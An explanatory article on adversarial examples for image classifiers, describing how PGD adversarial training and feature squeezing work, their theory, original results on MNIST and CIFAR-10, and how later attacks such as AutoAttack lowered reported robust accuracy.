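# PGD adversarial training and feature squeezing: how the two defences work, how they fail, and how they serve as baselines in robustness studies

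## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and the two kinds of defence

PGD adversarial training and feature squeezing are two methods for protecting image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on correctly labelled images altered by an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, left the classifier unchanged and checked its inputs. They simplified each image, for instance by reducing the number of colours, and flagged the image if this changed the classifier's prediction too much. Researchers have since used both methods as baselines for new defences and network architectures.

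An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make the best neural networks of the time misclassify images by adding changes too small for a person to notice. The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet correctly classified a photograph of a panda, but when the researchers shifted each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, it classified the result as a gibbon with high confidence. An image that fools one network often fools others, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on different images. Researchers call this property transferability.

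Adversarial examples matter for testing reliability as well as for security. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion cases. An attacker who deliberately searches for failures gives a far better idea of the worst case.

### Norms, budgets and datasets

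No classifier can withstand an attacker who may repaint the whole picture. A defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes are permissible. For images the last part is usually a perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Three norms are common. With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and δ standing for the list of changes to the pixels:

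- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all.

A greyscale image of four pixels is enough to show how they come apart.

| Changes to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| +0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

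The two changes are the same size in L2. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows the faint change to all four pixels but not the strong change to one, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the strong change. A robustness figure therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and ε.

All three norms are used to approximate how different two images look to a person. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) rely on earlier work that found such norms reasonable approximations, but add that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited because real attackers don't have to stay within the bounds. They still defend using these threat models, because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker without those limits.

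The experiments mostly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. The 2012 competition version of ImageNet has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers commonly resize these to 224 by 224 pixels, so each has about 150,000 values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. Results do not carry over between collections, because MNIST is by far the easiest to defend and ImageNet the hardest.

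The usual L∞ budgets, which Mądry and colleagues used, are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget can be about ten times larger because the digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after every pixel has changed by 0.3. A useful budget can't exceed 0.5, because a larger one lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey rectangle. A classifier can give that rectangle only one label, so with ten equally common classes it would be right on at most one image in ten.

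### The gradient and the one-step attack

Most attacks use the same calculus as training. The loss L(x, y) is large when the model gives a low probability to the correct label y of image x. Training computes how the loss varies with each of the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss varies with each pixel value. These derivatives form the loss gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative.

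Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the loss. This uses the whole L∞ budget in one step.

A linear classifier shows why such small steps do so much damage. Suppose it has 100 inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products to get a score, choosing class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Half the weights are +0.1 and half are −0.1. Suppose also that an image of class A has a score of +0.4 and the budget is ε = 0.05. FGSM lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but together the 100 changes lower it by 0.5, to −0.1,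 so the classifier chooses B.

In general the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is ε·m·n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the example's score would move by 50. Random noise is much less effective because its contributions mostly cancel. Moving each of the hundred inputs up or down by 0.05 with equal probability would typically shift the score by about 0.05, a tenth of the shift FGSM produces.

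For linear models, FGSM is the worst attack the L∞ budget permits. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it at ε = 0.25 on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. This explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. But Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from images to their adversarial counterparts and found that the network's raw score for the wrong class changed almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9). Both findings may hold, since a score can rise steadily despite many small changes in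 slope. Whatever the reason, FGSM also works on deep networks, and at ε = 0.25 it gave a maxout network an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST.

FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image. This weakens the attack where the loss surface curves, because the gradient soon changes away from that image. Stronger attacks, such as PGD, take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

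### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM fixes the budget and tries to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign a chosen wrong class. This is called a targeted attack, while an untargeted attack accepts any error. Their attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where the first term is the distortion in the chosen norm. The penalty f compares raw class scores and stays positive until the target class's score matches the highest of the others. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In their MNIST trials, a c below 0.1 rarely produced an adversarial example, whereas a c above 1 always did, but with needlessly large changes. They therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. When they compared variants of the method, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000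 gradient steps in each. The attack has versions for L0, L2 and L∞. Xu and colleagues found that the L∞ version took about 50 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 0.002 seconds for FGSM. The attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. Distillation had cut the success rate of older attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded against it every time.

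### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack has full access to the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attack can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) explains that a black-box attacker can work around this limit by training a surrogate model to imitate the target, running a white-box attack on the surrogate and relying on the resulting adversarial examples to transfer to the target. Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but the converse does not hold.

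A separate distinction, between static and adaptive attacks, matters more for judging defences. A static attack takes no account of the defence in place, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of it. A static attack can still be white-box with respect to the classifier, though people easily confuse static with black-box. In the original tests of feature squeezing, for example, Xu and colleagues gave their main attackers full access to the classifier but no knowledge that anything was checking the inputs.

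Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry and Goodfellow, consider tests that use only static attacks to be of very limited use. They borrow their reasoning from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm and keep only a replaceable key secret. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked. Most of these had come with adaptive tests, so even an adaptive test can miss attacks that succeed.

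### Gradient masking

Many defences looked strong because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel to pure black or pure white. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded image, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM returns the original image. A somewhat larger change can still push pixels across the rounding threshold and alter the prediction, but the gradient doesn't show the attacker which change to make.

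Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. Seven relied on this effect, and the three researchers defeated six of them completely and one in part. For operations such as rounding, they ran the model as designed but computed the gradient as if a smooth stand-in had replaced the rounding step. They also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious:

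- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget barely helps the attacker, or even an unlimited one fails to bring accuracy to zero.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Defenders want to know the accuracy under the worst change the budget permits, but for a network of realistic size this usually can't be computed. An attack searches for adversarial examples and may miss some that exist, so the measured robust accuracy can overestimate the worst-case accuracy but can't underestimate it. Proofs that no permitted change alters the model's prediction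 would give a lower bound, but they are much harder to obtain.

Results from Xu and colleagues show how loose the upper bound can be. They attacked an undefended MNIST network on 100 images that it had classified correctly. Under FGSM, with pixel changes of up to about 0.3, the network still classified 54% correctly. Accuracy fell to 9% under an iterated version of FGSM with changes of the same size, and to zero under the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, whose largest pixel changes averaged less than 0.3. An evaluation that used only FGSM would therefore have reported 54% robust accuracy for a network with no defence. Mądry and colleagues cite a more extreme case, an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and claimed 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which is well beyond the point where every image can become a grey rectangle.

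### One defence in the model, one at the input

The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) classes PGD training as a method that makes a model more robust and feature squeezing as one that detects attacks. Mądry and colleagues, who introduced PGD training, counted feature squeezing among the "important first steps" but objected that such work leaves unclear what it guarantees. They preferred to state the set of permissible changes first and then train against the worst of them. Xu and colleagues, who introduced feature squeezing, objected in the version of their paper for a February 2018 security conference that adversarial training takes a lot of computation, because it requires generating attacks and retraining the network. They also noted that PGD training had done worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. They combined the two defences on MNIST,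 which was easy because squeezing changes only the input.

The two defences are also measured differently. A PGD-trained model has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy, while a detector has a detection rate, the share of successful adversarial examples it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of unaltered inputs it flags by mistake. A detection rate of 85% is not equivalent to a robust accuracy of 85%, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which defence is better.

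A baseline is an established method that researchers test alongside a new one to show how much the new one improves on it. The comparison is fair only if both methods face the same threat model and attacks of comparable strength, because a weak attack on the new method raises its score without making it more robust.

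## How PGD training works and what the original experiments found

Ordinary training searches for parameters, written θ, that make the loss small on average over labelled images. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but let an attacker alter each image first. Their objective is:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can reach any point in a box around the image with sides of length 2ε. E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the network that finds, for each image, the permitted change that raises the loss the most. Training is the outer minimisation, which chooses the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Min-max objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from 1939.

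The objective sets a clear standard for success. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the loss is below 0.69, this probability is above one half, so the network chooses the correct class. If the worst loss on an image stays below 0.69, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whichever method the attacker uses, whereas a network that survives one particular attack may still be fooled by another.

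A linear classifier shows how the min-max objective changes what a model learns. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, the worst attack at ε = 0.05 lowers the score for an image of class A from +0.4 to −0.1. If a logistic function turns the scores into probabilities, the attack raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.74, and min-max training tries to reduce this higher loss. Suppose one input has a positive weight and a value of 0.03 in this image. Ordinary training would increase the weight because the input points towards class A. But the attacker can shift the input to −0.02, so training on the attacked image decreases the weight. An input of 0.3 would fall only to 0.25, so its weight would still grow. Over many images, the classifier stops relying on inputs whose signal is so weak that the attacker can reverse it.

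A single FGSM step solves the inner problem exactly on a linear model, but an attack can only approximate the solution on a deep network. Two earlier groups had trained with a min-max objective. They considered the inner problem hard and settled for one-step attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues used many steps.

### The algorithm

PGD training repeats the following procedure.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
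2. Move each image to a random point in its box by adding a random number between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values at the current point. Move every value by a fixed step α, upwards if its gradient entry is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the box: reset any value that now differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest permitted value.
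5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken k steps.
6. Compute the loss on the attacked batch with the correct labels and adjust the parameters to reduce it.

Steps 2 to 5 are the PGD attack, which researchers also use on its own to test finished models. One attack step is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where xᵗ is the image after t steps and Π is the projection onto the box around the original image. The parameters θ change only in step 6, which trains the network on attacked images alone.

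For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and k = 7, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 in the original image may therefore range from 92 to 108, and the random start might put it at 105.

| Attack step | Sign of the gradient entry | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 4 | − | 106 | 106 |

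In the second step, the value overshoots the limit and the projection returns it to 108, where it stays while the gradient entry is positive. Other pixels keep changing meanwhile, which can alter this pixel's effect on the loss. In the fourth step, the gradient entry is negative, so the value moves back down. FGSM could not have made this correction because it takes only one step.

The projection always limits the change from the original value of 100. If it limited the change from the latest value instead, a step of 2 would never exceed the limit of 8, and seven steps could move the pixel 14 levels from its starting point. Step size and step count also limit the attack. With seven steps of 2, a value that starts at 92 can reach 106 but not 108. For some later tests, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each, a total distance of 2.5ε, so that the attack could cross the whole box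 from any starting point and still move along its edge.

The attack accounts for most of the computation in PGD training. Each attack step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Seven attack steps and one parameter update therefore take eight forward-backward passes, whereas ordinary training takes one. The MNIST recipe, with 40 attack steps, takes 41. Mądry and colleagues saved some computation by running the attack only once per batch, since each image gets a new random start every time it reappears in training. Even so, *Adversarial training for free!*, which proposes a faster variant, describes the standard method as impractical for problems the size of ImageNet.

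### Danskin's theorem

The worst change to an image depends on the parameters, so a different change may become the worst when the parameters move. PGD training ignores this dependence when it computes the gradient for the update in step 6. As *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) explains, it treats the attacker's change as a constant. It therefore doesn't calculate how the attack would have gone with slightly different parameters.

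Mądry and colleagues justified the shortcut with a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image after the change δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over all δ in S. The theorem requires S to be compact, which for a set of pixel changes means closed and bounded. It also requires g to have a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in any direction h is then the largest value of h · ∇θ g(θ, δ*), where δ* ranges over all the changes that reach the maximum. If only one change reaches it, φ has an ordinary gradient:

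∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Step 6 computes this gradient. The shortcut works because a small change in the parameters moves a unique worst δ only slightly, and near a maximum such a shift makes no first-order difference to the loss. Once the worst δ is found, the trainer can therefore ignore how the attack found it and treat the attacked image as ordinary training data.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that two of the theorem's assumptions fail for their networks. First, the loss is not smooth, because the networks use ReLU and max-pooling units. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps positive ones, so its output has a kink at zero. A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of several numbers, so it has a kink wherever two of them tie for largest. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks form a set of measure zero, so training will practically never land exactly on one.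 But a parameter update can still jump across kinks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) allows for such jumps by adding constants to its smoothness assumptions that bound how much the gradient differs around a kink. It concludes that such units make the loss landscape of adversarial training more craggy.

The second failed assumption is that the attack finds the true maximum. PGD climbs towards a local maximum, and may not reach one in seven steps. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region within S, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. An update then makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found, but the argument doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere in S. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the theorem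 for approximate maximisers, but still assumes a continuously differentiable function, which rules out ReLU networks.

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, found a separate error in how the theorem was used to justify the training method. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any worst-case change reduces the worst loss, provided the gradient is not zero. This holds when there is a single worst change, but it can fail when several changes are equally bad.

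A small example with two parameters, u and v, shows how. Suppose the attacker has only two changes available. The first gives a loss of 1 + 3u + v and the second a loss of 1 − u + v. At u = v = 0, both losses equal 1. The gradient for the first change is (3, 1), so a small step against it might move u to −0.03 and v to −0.01. The first loss falls to 0.90, but the second rises to 1.02, so the worst loss goes up. A smaller step would still raise it, but by less. Lowering v alone by 0.01 would have reduced both losses to 0.99. The proof of the corollary showed that the worst loss rises along the gradient, then wrongly inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference is valid for a smooth function, but the maximum of two functions can rise in both directions.

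*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that a reliable update has to combine the gradients from all the tied changes. Latorre and colleagues based a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early in training and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals between layers. They wrote that current theory could not explain why.

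In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modelled adversarial training as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns playing their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even with a linear classifier, although the game has an equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

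The case for PGD training therefore rests mainly on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the step size of the parameter updates. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but that the training gives good robustness, at least against the type of change it used.

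### The loss-landscape experiment

A falling training loss is little evidence of robustness if PGD regularly misses changes to the image that raise the loss much more. A deep network's loss has many local maxima within the box, so PGD could stop at one far below the highest. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD on the same images from different random starting points, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

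They first plotted the loss during 20 runs on each image. It rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran the attack from 100,000 starting points per image, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. For any given image and network, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They were also much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

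The runs found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who followed that gradient alone would have missed them.

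Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the loss and its gradients, would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, and PGD can represent the whole class in training and testing. They compared this to cryptography, where systems need to be secure only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They called PGD the "optimal" first-order adversary in the first version of the paper and changed this to "reliable" in the final version.

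The experiment supports the conjecture only in part. A hundred thousand restarts are strong evidence that PGD, applied to one loss function, keeps reaching about the same maximum loss on ten images. They can't exclude a rare, much higher maximum, as Mądry and colleagues noted, and they don't test other gradient methods. The final version of the paper also reports that when the MNIST network was attacked under an L2 budget instead of an L∞ one, PGD greatly overestimated its robustness, and an attack that used no gradients exposed the weakness.

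The permitted change that produces the highest loss may also fail to cause an error, even when another permitted change would. Suppose a network chooses among three classes. One change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.40 and the other two with 0.30 each, so the network is still right, with a loss of 0.92. Another change leaves the correct class with 0.45 and gives one wrong class 0.50, so the network is wrong, although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first change and record the image as correctly classified. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024) regard using such a substitute for the error rate as a fundamental flaw in the min-max approach.

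### Network size and the choice of training attack

Solving the min-max problem well is of little use if even the best solution has a high loss, and for a given budget, how low the loss can go depends on the network. An ordinary classifier has to separate images of different classes, while a robust one has to keep the whole box around each image on the correct side of the boundary. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, a corner of its box is about 55 times as far from the centre, in Euclidean distance, as the nearest face is. A boundary that separates the images may cut through many of these corners, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need a more complicated boundary and therefore a larger network.

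The original experiments tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a very small network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. Its size was then doubled repeatedly, up to 16 times the original. With PGD training at ε = 0.3, the small networks gave every image the same label. The same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training, so classifying digits under attack requires a larger network than classifying unaltered ones.

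The original CIFAR-10 experiments compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. Each network was trained separately on unaltered images, FGSM images and PGD images, and its accuracy was then measured on the full test set. The attacks used ε = 8, and the PGD attack used in testing ran for 20 steps.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
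|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM images classified FGSM-attacked images even more accurately than unaltered ones, which is suspicious because an attack should make images harder to classify. Under PGD, they got every test image wrong. Mądry and colleagues explained that FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that a network can learn to recognise them, an effect known as label leaking. With smaller budgets, the loss is often close to linear within the box, so FGSM finds nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

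Widening the PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. The training loss on attacked images changed far more, falling from 1.11 for the standard network to 0.0218 for the wide one. A loss of 0.0218 corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 98%. The wide network had thus learned to resist attacks on its training images almost perfectly, yet it misclassified more than half of the attacked test images. The main obstacle had shifted from fitting attacked training images to generalizing to new ones.

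### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues' main MNIST experiment used a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images but only 6.4% of those perturbed by FGSM. They then trained it against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used the wide network and the seven-step recipe above. The table gives the accuracy of the two PGD-trained networks under different attacks. Where the settings differ, the MNIST setting comes first.

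| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 or 7 steps | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 100 or 20 steps | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps with 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 40 or 30 steps | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The main results, from 2017, are 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, the lowest figure in each column. The CIFAR-10 result was a large improvement on the 3.5% that the same wide network achieved after ordinary training, though Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory". The records are now far higher, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget, under a stronger set of attacks.

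The MNIST column shows why robust accuracy should be reported with its attack settings. On the same network, more attack steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and Mądry and colleagues reported that other settings lowered it little further.

The attack in the Carlini-Wagner row uses PGD to maximise a different loss, based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong one. It was slightly weaker than ordinary PGD on both datasets, as the conjecture about first-order attacks would predict. But because it still used PGD to search, it tested the choice of loss more than the choice of search method.

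Attacks through a substitute network were much weaker. The last row of the table shows attacks through copies that had also undergone PGD training. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples from a network with ordinary training did almost no harm, and the PGD-trained network still classified 86.0% correctly. When both networks were wide and had ordinary training, the same kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred less well when networks were larger or were trained against stronger attacks.

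They also tested the trained networks against attacks with other budgets. Accuracy was equal or higher when the budget was below the training value. Above it, CIFAR-10 accuracy declined gradually, but MNIST accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε = 0.3. The first layer of the MNIST network may explain this drop. It used only three of its 32 filters, and each of these had a single nonzero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter sets every pixel below some brightness to zero and passes on the rest. A black background pixel brightened by 0.3 can therefore still come out as zero, but a slightly larger change may cross the threshold.

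The network had thus learned something close to the reduction in grey levels that Xu and colleagues applied by hand. Thresholding suits handwritten digits but would destroy much of the information in a colour photograph, which probably accounts for part of the gap between the two datasets. The thresholds alone don't make a network robust, however. When Mądry and colleagues built them and the other features they had found into a network without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

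The team published its code and invited other researchers to attack the networks. In the *mnist challenge* (2017), participants first attacked a network whose parameters were secret. One entry from September 2017 reduced the target network's accuracy to 92.76% with adversarial examples generated by a second neural network. The team released the parameters in October, and the challenge continued with white-box attacks.

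## What stronger and different attacks do to PGD-trained models

PGD training aims to protect a network only against changes within the perturbation budget used in training. Some later attacks searched within that budget more thoroughly and found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, so the original robust accuracy figures were too high. Others succeeded with changes outside the budget, such as a larger ε, another norm or a rotation. These attacks show how narrow the protection is, but they don't contradict the original figures, which covered only changes within the budget.

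### The challenge networks

The two networks that Mądry's team offered for public attack give the cleanest record of the first weakness, because everyone attacked the same parameters on the same 10,000 test images. The white-box leaderboard for the MNIST network, in *mnist challenge*, stayed open until May 2022. The main steps down at ε = 0.3 were:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one start | 92.52% |
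| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | Gradient attack on the score gap to the best target class | 88.85% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

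Restarting PGD 50 times lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 points. New attacks over nearly four years then lowered it by another 1.62 points, or 162 images.

The CIFAR-10 network fell by a similar amount. It has the same wide design as the network in the original paper but was trained separately, so its figures differ slightly. On the network's leaderboard, *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), 20 steps of PGD left 47.04% accuracy at ε = 8/255. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng lowered this to 45.21% with ten restarts of PGD and to 44.71% with the Distributionally Adversarial Attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then lowered it to 44.04% with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard robustness test.

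### Why ordinary PGD can overstate robustness

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. A large fixed step keeps jumping over the maximum, while a small one may settle near a poor maximum close to the starting point. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value their own method reached, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

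Cross-entropy can make PGD fail because its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 4 and two other classes scores of 2 and 1, so the correct class has a probability of 0.84. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 does not change the ranking of the classes for any image, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient also becomes zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged.

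A CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues (2019) had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack using cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, but an attack using a different loss reduced it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein found that the model's gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and that dividing its scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

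Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. A run of 100 steps at ε = 8 starts with a step size of 16, enough to cross the whole box. APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since that check and the step size did not change then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. The early steps explore the box, and the later ones refine the best result. Every update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement.

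One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw class scores z:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 4, 2 and 1, this ratio is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The ratio becomes positive only when the network is wrong. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

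The choice of loss affected accuracy more than the step size did. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with DLR.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's output scores and no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It tries random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

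An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This rule matters because some attacks fail completely on some models. Against a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020), which had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples. The DLR attack lowered accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and the four together to 18.50%.

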